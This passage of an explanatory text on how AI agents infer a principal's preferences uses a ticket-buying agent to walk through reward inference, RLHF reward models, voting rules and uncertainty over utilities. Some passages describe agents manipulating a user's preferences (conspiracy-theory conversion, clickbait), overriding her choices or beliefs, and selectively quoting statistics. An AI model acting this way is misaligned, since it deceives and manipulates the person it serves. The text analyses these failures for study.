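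Researchers therefore need a way to choose among the reward functions that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that early methods chose the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward function, but it also assumes that the principal cares a lot about the difference, when she may be nearly indifferent. The softmax model also excludes the zero reward function, because under it someone with no preferences would choose at random. A regular habit is therefore evidence that she wants something.

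### Three reasons to buy ticket A

A regular habit may still have several explanations. Suppose the principal's utility is minus the cost, and she has bought ticket A, the fixed fare of 100 euros, for every trip so far. She may think she is more than 57% likely to travel, in which case A has the highest expected utility. She may be using maximin, which selects A whatever the probability. Or she may have compared A only with waiting, because the website hid ticket B. A has a higher expected utility than waiting if her probability of travelling is above about 42%.

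The agent could copy her habit as long as nothing changes. But suppose the seller now offers ticket D, the promotional fare that costs 30 euros if she travels and 300 if she doesn't, and the agent can see all four options.

| Why she bought A | A | B | C: wait | D | What the agent should buy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the trip an 80% chance | 100 | 132 | 192 | 84 | D |
| She uses maximin | 100 | 160 | 240 | 300 | A |
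| She gives the trip a 50% chance and never saw B | 100 | 90 | 120 | 165 | B |

(The figures are average costs, except in the maximin row, which gives the highest possible cost.)

Fifty more purchases of A from the same menu wouldn't help the agent choose between these explanations, and the wrong choice can be expensive. If the agent assumes an 80% chance and buys D, but her 50% estimate is right, she pays 165 euros on average instead of 90. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about what a person could choose from can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inference.

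### Preferences and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even watching her in every possible situation, including menus with ticket D, would not settle the matter if the agent knows nothing about how she makes decisions.

They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, with all its skill and all its errors. The agent sees only the resulting policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner $p$ turns that reward function into that policy:

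$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the rewards are. Any preferences are therefore compatible with anything the principal does, if she makes suitable errors.

Three of the explanations that always fit are clearly absurd.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every reward is zero | She follows her policy regardless of rewards |
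| Exactly what she does, which earns 1 each time, while anything else earns 0 | She takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anything except what she does, which earns −1 each time, while anything else earns 0 | She takes the lowest immediate reward |

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Since running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. But each absurd explanation is that program with a few lines added, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

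Choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour also doesn't distinguish her tastes from their opposites. One explanation is that she wants to save money and is fairly good at it. A second reverses every reward and has the planner reverse them back before it decides. Under the second explanation, she wants to waste money but is so bad at it that she keeps saving some. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

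These proofs depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language, because one can always invent a language that makes a favoured explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate account of a person's errors would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposites doesn't need this argument, and it is enough on its own to show that the razor fails.

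The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, a physicist can use either. The ambiguity matters for an agent because it acts on its theory of what its principal wants, as well as predicting what she will do. For example, an agent that believes she wants to waste money will help her waste it.

### Assumptions, speech and new menus

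People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, and that a builder has to supply some too. For tickets, even a modest assumption helps a lot. If the builder assumes that she would rather pay less when all else is equal, he excludes the explanation that she wants to waste money.

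The builder also needs assumptions about the principal's errors. The softmax model treats them as random, but many are systematic. Suppose the principal means to book early, puts it off every time, and pays 240 euros at the last minute. A softmax agent will infer that she likes waiting. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues built models that allow for such habits, including giving too much weight to the present, and that infer a person's biases and preferences together. Their agent could conclude that she would be glad to have the ticket bought on Monday. But someone who sensibly keeps her options open could make the same purchases, so how much procrastination the agent infers depends partly on how much its builder expected.

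Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. One method, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising, starts from a softmax-like planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. In a 2019 study, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the rewards in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties.

The agent can also use what the principal says as evidence. If she says "I never saw the refundable one", the agent can drop two of the three explanations for ticket A. But talking is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it, and her words are also consistent with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. The agent has to assume that she mostly means what she says, which is reasonable for someone who wants a ticket. Her judgement of her own errors is less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann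 cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

New menus help with a different part of the problem. Once ticket D is on sale and the principal has seen every fare, her choice separates the three explanations, because under each one she would buy a different ticket (D, A or B). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can remove this kind of ambiguity by seeing optimal behaviour under all possible odds. But the observer must know that the behaviour is optimal. If the principal buys A, she may be using maximin, or she may have clicked on it from habit.

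Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Most people could settle the question by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she would then act on what she wants.

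### When the model of the principal is nearly right

Skalse and Abate examine whether a builder can reasonably settle for roughly correct assumptions, starting with the case where the assumptions are exactly right.

If the principal follows the softmax model and the agent knows her full policy, the agent can work out how she ranks all the plans open to her. Several reward functions still fit, but they all give the same ranking. The agent learns less if it assumes that she always acts optimally. For example, if she always waits, the agent can infer that waiting is best for her, but not which ticket she would want if she couldn't wait.

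Both conclusions hold only while the odds and the discount factor stay the same. When the trip has a 10% chance of happening, waiting costs the principal 240 euros or nothing, for an average reward of −24. A reward function that gives −60 if the trip happens and −20 if it doesn't has the same average, so it fits her choices equally well. If the chance rises to 40%, her true average for waiting becomes −96, and she should switch to B, which scores −76. Under the false rewards, waiting scores −36, so the agent keeps waiting. The same problem arose in the freelancer example, when the agent replaced her beliefs.

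Even a small change in the odds can produce a large error. If a learned reward function overstates the reward for waiting by 9,000 euros when the trip happens and understates it by 1,000 when it doesn't, the two errors cancel out when the chance of the trip is exactly 10%. At 11% they add 100 euros to the average, so waiting looks better than every ticket. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard models, if the odds change even slightly, a reward function learned at the old odds may be as far from the true one as the true one's exact opposite is.

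The discount factor has the same effect. If she values a euro next week at 0.9 euros now, a bonus of 900 euros this week and a charge of 1,000 next week cancel out and don't affect her choices. If the agent plans with a factor of 0.95, it counts the pair as a loss of 50 euros.

These results also mean that if the agent is even slightly wrong about the odds she faced or how much she discounts the future, it cannot guarantee that the utilities it infers are moderately close to hers. The softmax model tolerates an error in $\beta$, but a model that assumes perfectly optimal choices is unsafe if her choices depart from that assumption at all.

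The theorems describe the worst case. A sensible builder would not consider a traveller who gains thousands of euros when she has to buy a last-minute fare. He can rule out the false rewards in these examples by assuming that her utility depends only on the size of the bill. That assumption may be wrong for people like the freelancer, but he can ask about that. Skalse and Abate also admit that one of their results, about small errors in the observed policy, relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. Making the model more accurate is therefore still worthwhile, even though no one can guarantee how much a given improvement will help.

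The 2026 experiments by Ellis and Huang and by Wojtowicz and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest that a few choices can be good evidence of what people prefer, though people's own corrections sometimes improve the predictions. But an agent can predict someone's choices accurately without knowing her utilities. All three explanations of why the principal chose ticket A predict her purchases perfectly until the seller offers ticket D or she notices ticket B.

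### When the agent changes the principal's preferences

An agent that deals with its principal every week can change her tastes, which so far have stayed the same while the agent studied them. In an earlier example, an agent kept warning its principal about cancellations until she always asked for refundable fares. If the agent then learns from her purchases, it will conclude that she strongly dislikes risk and will have no reason to stop the warnings. When the chance that she will travel is 10%, she now pays an average of 10 euros more per trip than if she waited, because the agent made her worry about cancellations.

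*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds such changes to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In the paper's model, a person has a different reward function in each *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and the agent's actions can move her from one state to another.

In their main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. An agent that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would have wanted the agent never to start, and the converted Bob, who wants it to continue, so the agent's designer has to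 decide whose standard to use.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each.

| What the agent serves | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | It can ignore every objection she had along the way |
| Her preferences at the start | She can't change her mind |
| The preferences she would have had without the agent | It can't help her improve on them |
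| Her preferences at each moment, provided it doesn't alter how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her reaction to the next step only | It plans badly and can still influence her |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it |
| Only plans that are at least as good as inaction by all her possible preferences | Often only inaction qualifies |

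Serving the principal's initial preferences seems safest for a ticket agent, since it gains nothing from changing her preferences if it will ignore the new ones, though it may still change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues describe a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

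Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Bob, because the first conspiracy theory scores badly. But an agent that plans this way will always choose *clickbait*, a headline that promises more than the article delivers, because clickbait scores well immediately and destroys the reader's trust only later.

Armstrong and Mindermann find a related danger in agents that know their principal makes mistakes. If the agent is sure what she wants and can control what she does, it scores higher on her reward function by overriding her imperfect choices. It may even gain by giving her new preferences that are very easy to satisfy, if it sees a small chance that these would count as her real ones. Agents that stay uncertain about her utilities, which a later section covers, are partly a response to this problem.

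Carroll and colleagues support their argument with small invented examples, not measurements of how much real agents change people. They also note that the mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. With a different story, the same numbers in Bob's example could describe influence that most people would welcome. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

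The ticket agent's builder can avoid some of the damage by recording each warning with the purchase that followed, and by having the agent leave the warnings out of some bookings. If the principal buys refundable fares only after a warning, the agent has learned more about the effect of its warnings than about her preferences.

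## Learning tastes and beliefs from data about many people

An agent can't learn from its principal's purchases before she has made any, but it may have data about thousands of other travellers. It can use this data to make a first guess at her tastes and at the chance that her trip will happen. The data can be evidence that her beliefs are mistaken, but not that her tastes are. If she expects a cancellation when most trips like hers go ahead, she may well be mistaken, but she isn't mistaken to like early trains even if most travellers hate them.

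### A database of patients

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), an early example from medicine, describes a program that advises pregnant women on testing for Down's syndrome. A woman can choose chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling increases it more, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier. The best plan therefore depends on how she feels about a miscarriage, an abortion and a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often used one utility function for every patient, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

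Asking each woman for all her utilities would take too long. The decision has 108 possible outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, a companion paper first presented in 2000, report that interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so 66 would take more than six hours.

The program started instead from the answers of 51 women who had each valued 22 outcomes for an earlier study. It used them to estimate how common different utilities were, and the resulting probability distribution was its initial estimate for a new patient. It then found the plan with the highest expected utility under that distribution and estimated how much utility she could expect to lose by following it instead of the plan that was best for her. If the expected loss was below a threshold, it stopped. Otherwise it asked her a yes/no question about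 a gamble, updated the distribution and repeated the calculation.

A ticket agent could do the same. Suppose its database shows that 70% of customers have a utility equal to minus the cost. The other 30% are risk-averse and have the utilities from the earlier example (−7.2, −60, −108 and −240 for bills of 20, 100, 160 and 240 euros). The trip has a 10% chance of happening.

| | Share of customers | B: refundable ticket | C: wait |
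|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is minus the cost | 70% | −34 | −24 |
| Risk-averse | 30% | −17.3 | −24 |
| Average | | −29 | −24 |

If the agent knows nothing else about a new customer, it should wait. There is a 30% chance that she would have been 6.7 points better off with B, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 6.7, or about 2 points. The agent can remove this loss by asking whether she would rather pay 100 euros for certain or take a 65% chance of paying nothing and a 35% chance of paying 240. Only a risk-averse customer would pay the 100 euros. The agent asks if its threshold is 1 point, but not if it is 3.

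Chajewska and colleagues tried two thresholds on the patients. With the looser one, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its advice lost her an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter one, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was at most 0.015. No woman needed more than 16 questions. The women in the original study had valued 22 outcomes, and valuing each outcome normally takes a series of such questions.

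A few questions are enough because most differences between people don't affect the decision. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013, first presented in 1998), Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues studied the utilities of 55 women and found that only four of the 18 plans they considered were best for any of them. Their method sorted women into groups with at most six yes/no questions for teenagers and five for 45-year-olds.

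Both results come from replaying recorded utilities, so they don't include the mistakes that a new patient might make in answering. The records are also uncertain, because the 51 women had valued the outcomes by two methods that are known to give very different numbers. The approach also assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have lived through an outcome tend to rate it higher than people who only imagine it, so a program that relies on data from one group could give the other bad advice.

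### Scoring replies from comparisons

Developers of language models collect data that are much easier to get, by showing someone two replies to the same prompt and recording which one she prefers. A *reward model* learns from many such comparisons to give any reply a numerical score. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning programs on people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. Developers of chatbots have since adopted the approach under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

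Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}.$$

This is the softmax model with two options and a consistency parameter of 1. For each pair in which someone preferred $y^+$, the training loss is

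$$-\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x).$$

Suppose a user asks how to book a trip that may be cancelled, and a rater prefers the reply that mentions refundable tickets. If the model scores that reply 1 point above the other, it gives the rater's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the reply 1 point below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of the replies people prefer and lowers the others. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

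The method has changed little, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, still calls this the most common objective for reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical recipe, which starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the result on human comparisons. In that work, one pass through the data worked better than several. The data have changed more than the method has. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on the judgements of language models, so a "preference" may be one model's guess at what a person would have liked.

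The trained reward model can steer a language model in two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes several replies and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a reply can score well without being good. A ticket agent built on such a model therefore reflects many other people's tastes before it has any information about its principal.

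### When the raters disagree

The formula has no variable for the person who made the comparison. Suppose 60% of raters always travel as planned and 40% often cancel. Reply X recommends the cheapest fixed ticket. Reply Y also explains the refundable one, and this extra explanation is a slight nuisance to the first group but essential to the second.

| | Share of raters | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
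|---|---|---|---|
| Always travel | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Often cancel | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Reply X beats reply Y by 60 to 40 in the comparisons, so the reward model scores X higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Y has a much higher average rating, but the reward model misses this because comparisons record only which reply each person prefers, not how much.

More comparisons wouldn't help. If the people who often cancel had rated X at 0.95 instead of 0, they would still have preferred Y, and the comparisons would still have come out 60 to 40. But X would have had the higher average, by 0.98 to 0.94. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when an unobserved factor, which they call *hidden context*, affects people's choices, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by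 average utility, even from unlimited data. Hidden context may be who the rater is, her mood, or whether someone told her to judge helpfulness or safety.

Average utility requires a common scale across people. The average favours Y only if a point on one person's scale counts the same as a point on another's. If the majority's points counted seven times as much, X would win. The medical researchers fixed their scale by giving the woman's own death a utility of 0 for everyone, presuming that everyone finds it equally bad. People's ratings of travel advice have no comparably clear reference point.

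### The vote hidden in the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Training stops changing an option's score when the share of comparisons the model predicts it will win, averaged over its rivals, matches the share it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the final scores rank the options by the share of comparisons they actually win.

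With two options, Borda count just follows the majority. With three, it may not. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Adding up the pairwise votes gives

| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 5 | 2 | 7 |
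| Green | 0 | | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | | 6 |

and red wins, although three people out of five like blue best. Without green in the data, blue would have beaten red by 3 to 2. Green thus affects the result as the unsold ticket D did under minimax regret, and a developer who adds a few poor replies to the data may change which of the good ones the model favours.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 votes, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Raters paid by the hour may have no reason to do this, but customers whose feedback trains a booking assistant might, and a hotel chain posing as customers would.

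Borda count is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option's utility, independently, as small errors of judgement might. It fails when one group cares far more than another about particular options, as when people who often cancel care far more about refunds than other people do.

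### Measuring the spread, or choosing the vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to have the model estimate a range of utilities for each reply instead of one score. In one version, each reply $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large standard deviation is a sign that people disagree about the reply.

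They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which was which. They then had each reward model score pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
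|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread over fixed utility levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each reply near the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that some raters would strongly reject. Estimating the spread didn't help by itself. A cautious travel assistant could score options the same way and prefer Y, which nobody rates below 0.9. But a 60–40 split between two replies fits strong and weak objections equally well, so the assistant would need other comparisons to learn that nobody rates Y lower.

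Other researchers prefer to choose the voting rule openly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training loss implies some voting rule. It describes losses that approximate rules that always pick the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. *Jackpot!* favours *maximal lotteries*, which pick a reply at random, with probabilities set so that no single reply would beat the lottery in a majority vote. In the colour example, a maximal lottery always picks blue. If the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, it would pick each colour a third of the time.

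*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares such rules by their *distortion*, which is the best possible average utility divided by the average the rule achieves, in the worst case. Suppose people choose by the softmax model with consistency $\beta$. Then no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 10$ this is about 5, so any rule may achieve as little as a fifth of the possible average. When $\beta$ is large, the worst case for Borda count is about twice as bad as for maximal lotteries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a less pessimistic reply from the same year, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

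A better voting rule would not help a ticket agent much, though. Maximal lotteries also select X in the 60–40 example, because a majority prefers it. Collecting ratings instead of comparisons would select Y, if everyone used the scale the same way. But the agent works for one person at a time, and it would do best to give X to those who always travel and Y to those who often cancel, so that everyone gets a reply she rates at 1.

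### Models of one person

A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as input, such as her earlier questions or an estimate of which type of user she is. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on 2,830 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply met the user's personal criteria and the other deliberately avoided them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the reply that met the criteria higher. All five models started from the same small language model.

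| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| GPO | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |

The best designs gained almost ten points on lifestyle questions but nothing on arts questions. PAL did about as well as random guessing. The data contained only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several. For the same reason, the results are more informative about new users than about regular ones.

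Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, beat all of these with 72% to 76%, despite having no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to an overlap between what one person wants and what everyone wants. Their annotators also rated the rejected replies somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones, so a model could often find the right reply by judging quality alone.

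Better scores on such a test may not mean that people like the results. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used language models to extract facts about users from their real conversations with chatbots, pick the facts relevant to a new prompt and write a personalised reply. Human judges found the reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language models acting as judges gave it inflated scores. Reward models trained on the human judgements matched them only modestly.

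Many errors occurred before the models wrote any reply. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Models also classed 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. A travel agent that made these errors might start suggesting fares from Lyon after a single search for the city.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag facts that the conversation didn't support, and sent the flagged facts back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. But the annotators were hired judges and the users were anonymous, so nobody could ask the users whether the facts were true or the replies useful.

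Data about other people are most useful as a starting point for learning about the principal. The agent can infer from them that she is probably risk-averse, or that someone who travels with children will care about seats. If she then says she doesn't mind standing, the agent should believe her, however unusual that is.

### Which trips are similar?

Beliefs differ from tastes because a person's beliefs can be wrong. The medical program took the probability of Down's syndrome from medical knowledge, given a woman's age, instead of asking her how likely she thought it was. It then combined that probability with her own utilities. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues explicitly assume that the probabilities in the model stay the same from user to user and only the utilities change.

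A ticket agent can estimate the chance of a trip by counting how often similar trips went ahead. *Probability Estimation in Face of Irrelevant Information* (2013) points out that estimating probabilities separately from utilities lets an agent use more past data. A cancelled trip is evidence about cancellations even if that traveller's tastes were quite different from the current user's. But the agent has to decide which trips count as similar. Suppose its records contain the following.

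| Past trips | Number | Went ahead | Share | Best option if utility is minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business trips | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | B |
| Client hadn't confirmed by Monday | 200 | 60 | 30% | B |
| Same client | 20 | 3 | 15% | Wait |
| Same client, not confirmed by Monday | 4 | 0 | 0% | Wait |

The principal's trip belongs to all four classes. The narrowest class describes it best but contains only four trips, which is too few to conclude that the trip is impossible.

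The agent can use a chi-squared test to check whether a detail matters. Here the test compares the client's 3 trips out of 20 with the 397 out of 980 for everyone else. If the client made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the agent has some reason to keep the client in the description. But it shouldn't rely too heavily on such tests, because if it tests fifty irrelevant details, it can expect one to look this convincing by luck.

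The agent can also blend the classes. For example, it could count the general 40% as ten extra trips with this client, four of which went ahead. That gives 7 trips out of 30, or 23%, and the agent buys B. If it counts the general figure as only four extra trips, the estimate is 19% and the agent waits. The right weight for the general figure depends on how much clients differ from one another, which the agent can estimate from its records if they cover enough clients.

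### When the principal and the records disagree

Now suppose the agent has only the general records, from which it estimates the chance at 40%, while the principal believes it is 10%. If utility is minus the cost, waiting is best at 10% and B is best at 40%. The agent has to use one of these figures or something in between.

| | Average loss if the chance is 10% | Average loss if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
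| Wait | 0 | 20 |
| Buy B | 10 | 0 |

Waiting wrongly is twice as bad as buying B wrongly, so the agent should buy B if it estimates more than a one-in-three chance that the records are right.

The principal may know things that the records leave out. If the client told her that his budget had gone, her 10% already accounts for how often trips fall through in general, and replacing it with 40% would discard what she learned from him. The records may also be biased. A booking site records trips for which people bought tickets but misses many that fell through earlier, so its 40% could be too high for someone who hasn't bought anything yet.

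The agent is also acting at her request, and a person is entitled to take risks with her own money that others think unwise. An agent that replaces her beliefs whenever it disagrees with them could justify almost any purchase as what she would have wanted if she knew better. If it inferred her utilities from her choices, it may have no right to replace her probabilities with its own at all, because choices alone don't separate utilities from probabilities, as the freelancer example showed.

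On the other hand, she wants to get to her meeting without paying more than she has to. She values her 10% estimate only as a means to that, and a wrong estimate gets in the way. If she would drop it on seeing the records, an agent that keeps to it follows her instructions but works against her aims, which costs her 20 euros on average. People often hire an expert because the expert knows the odds better than they do. A patient who believes that a test is harmless still expects her doctor to use the real risk of miscarriage.

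Her own past forecasts would be better evidence than either figure. If she has said "10%" about twenty earlier trips and eight of them went ahead, her private information doesn't help much, and the agent should use something near 40%. If only two went ahead, she is a good judge of her own trips, and the agent doesn't need the general records. An agent that books for her every week can collect these figures without asking her anything extra.

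The agent can tell a new customer how her estimate differs from its records. It might say that 40% of business trips in its records went ahead, that she had said 10%, and that at 40% it would buy the refundable ticket instead of waiting. If she gives a reason for her figure, such as the client's budget, the agent keeps it. If she hadn't thought about it and now says 25%, the agent buys B, which then costs 55 euros on average against 60 for waiting. The agent may also learn from her answer that it was mistaken about her tastes, for instance if she accepts the 40% and still wants to wait.

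The agent should discuss a disagreement with its user only when it would change the purchase. If the two estimates are 10% and 15%, it would wait either way, so the difference isn't worth her time. It also needs her instructions for when it can't reach her and the fare is about to rise. For an ordinary ticket, using the better evidence seems a sensible default if she has agreed to it in advance and can overrule it. The case for this is weaker when her private information matters more, such as when the trip depends on whether she feels well enough to go.

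Telling her is fair only if the agent chooses its statistics fairly. An agent run by the ticket seller could truthfully quote the 40% for all business trips and omit the 15% for this client. She would then buy the refundable ticket because of the less relevant figure.

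## Choosing while the principal's utilities are uncertain

An agent that has questioned its principal, studied her purchases and looked at data about other travellers may still find that several utility functions fit the evidence. For example, the traveller who preferred trains to planes and refundable fares to fixed ones found that the refundable train tickets had sold out. She could have either a fixed-fare train ticket with a window seat (X) or a refundable plane ticket with an aisle seat (Y). Her statements fit both a utility function that gives more weight to the train and one that gives more weight to the refund, and the agent has to buy a ticket without knowing which function is hers.

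### Averaging over the candidates

The obvious method is to treat her tastes like any other uncertain fact. The agent gives each candidate utility function $u_i$ a probability $q_i$, works out an act's expected utility $EU_i(a)$ under each candidate, and averages the results:

$$EEU(a) = \sum_i q_i \, EU_i(a).$$

The medical program in the previous section chose plans for new patients this way. This method is called *expected expected utility*. Boutilier (2003) found in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* that the method's choices depend on exactly how the builder represents each candidate. Suppose the two candidates are equally likely.

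| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Average | Candidate 2, multiplied by 4 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: fixed-fare train | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y: refundable plane | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

The agent first buys the train ticket. Multiplying candidate 2 by 4 changes none of the preferences it describes, because a utility function has no natural unit, but the agent now buys the plane ticket. The multiplication has the same effect on the choice as raising the probability of candidate 2 from 50% to 80%. (Adding a constant to a candidate is harmless, since every act gains the same amount.)

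The builder therefore needs a common scale. Chajewska and colleagues assumed that the utility functions in their database already had one. But several scales are reasonable, and they can lead to different purchases. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two because the methods it combines need different ones. In one, the weights on the attributes add up to 1, and in the other, the squares of the weights add up to 1.

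An agent can scale a candidate utility function so that its weights add up to 1 or so that their squares do. Both scales describe one person's preferences equally well, but when the agent averages utilities over several candidates, the choice of scale can change which option ranks first. Suppose a principal is equally likely to care only about price or to care equally about price and comfort. Ticket P scores 0.8 on price and 0 on comfort, and ticket Q scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the weights add up to 1, P has the higher average utility, 0.60 to 0.575. If their squares add up to 1, Q does, 0.71 to 0.68.

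### Two fixed points

Boutilier turned to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which averaging gives sensible decisions. One sufficient condition is that all the candidate utility functions agree on a best and a worst outcome, and the builder sets their utilities to 1 and 0 under every candidate. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) call these two outcomes *anchor outcomes*.

Under every utility function that fits the traveller's statements, the best ticket is a refundable train ticket with a window seat and the worst is a fixed-fare plane ticket with a window seat. These two tickets anchor the scale at 1 and 0, so a utility of 0.8 for X means she finds X exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best ticket and a 20% chance of the worst. Suppose the candidates are as follows.

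| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: fixed-fare train | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Y: refundable plane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

We can now read the averages as chances of getting the best ticket. Buying X is like giving her a 55% chance, and buying Y is like giving her a 40% chance. We can no longer multiply candidate 2 by 4, because the best ticket would then have a utility of 4 instead of 1.

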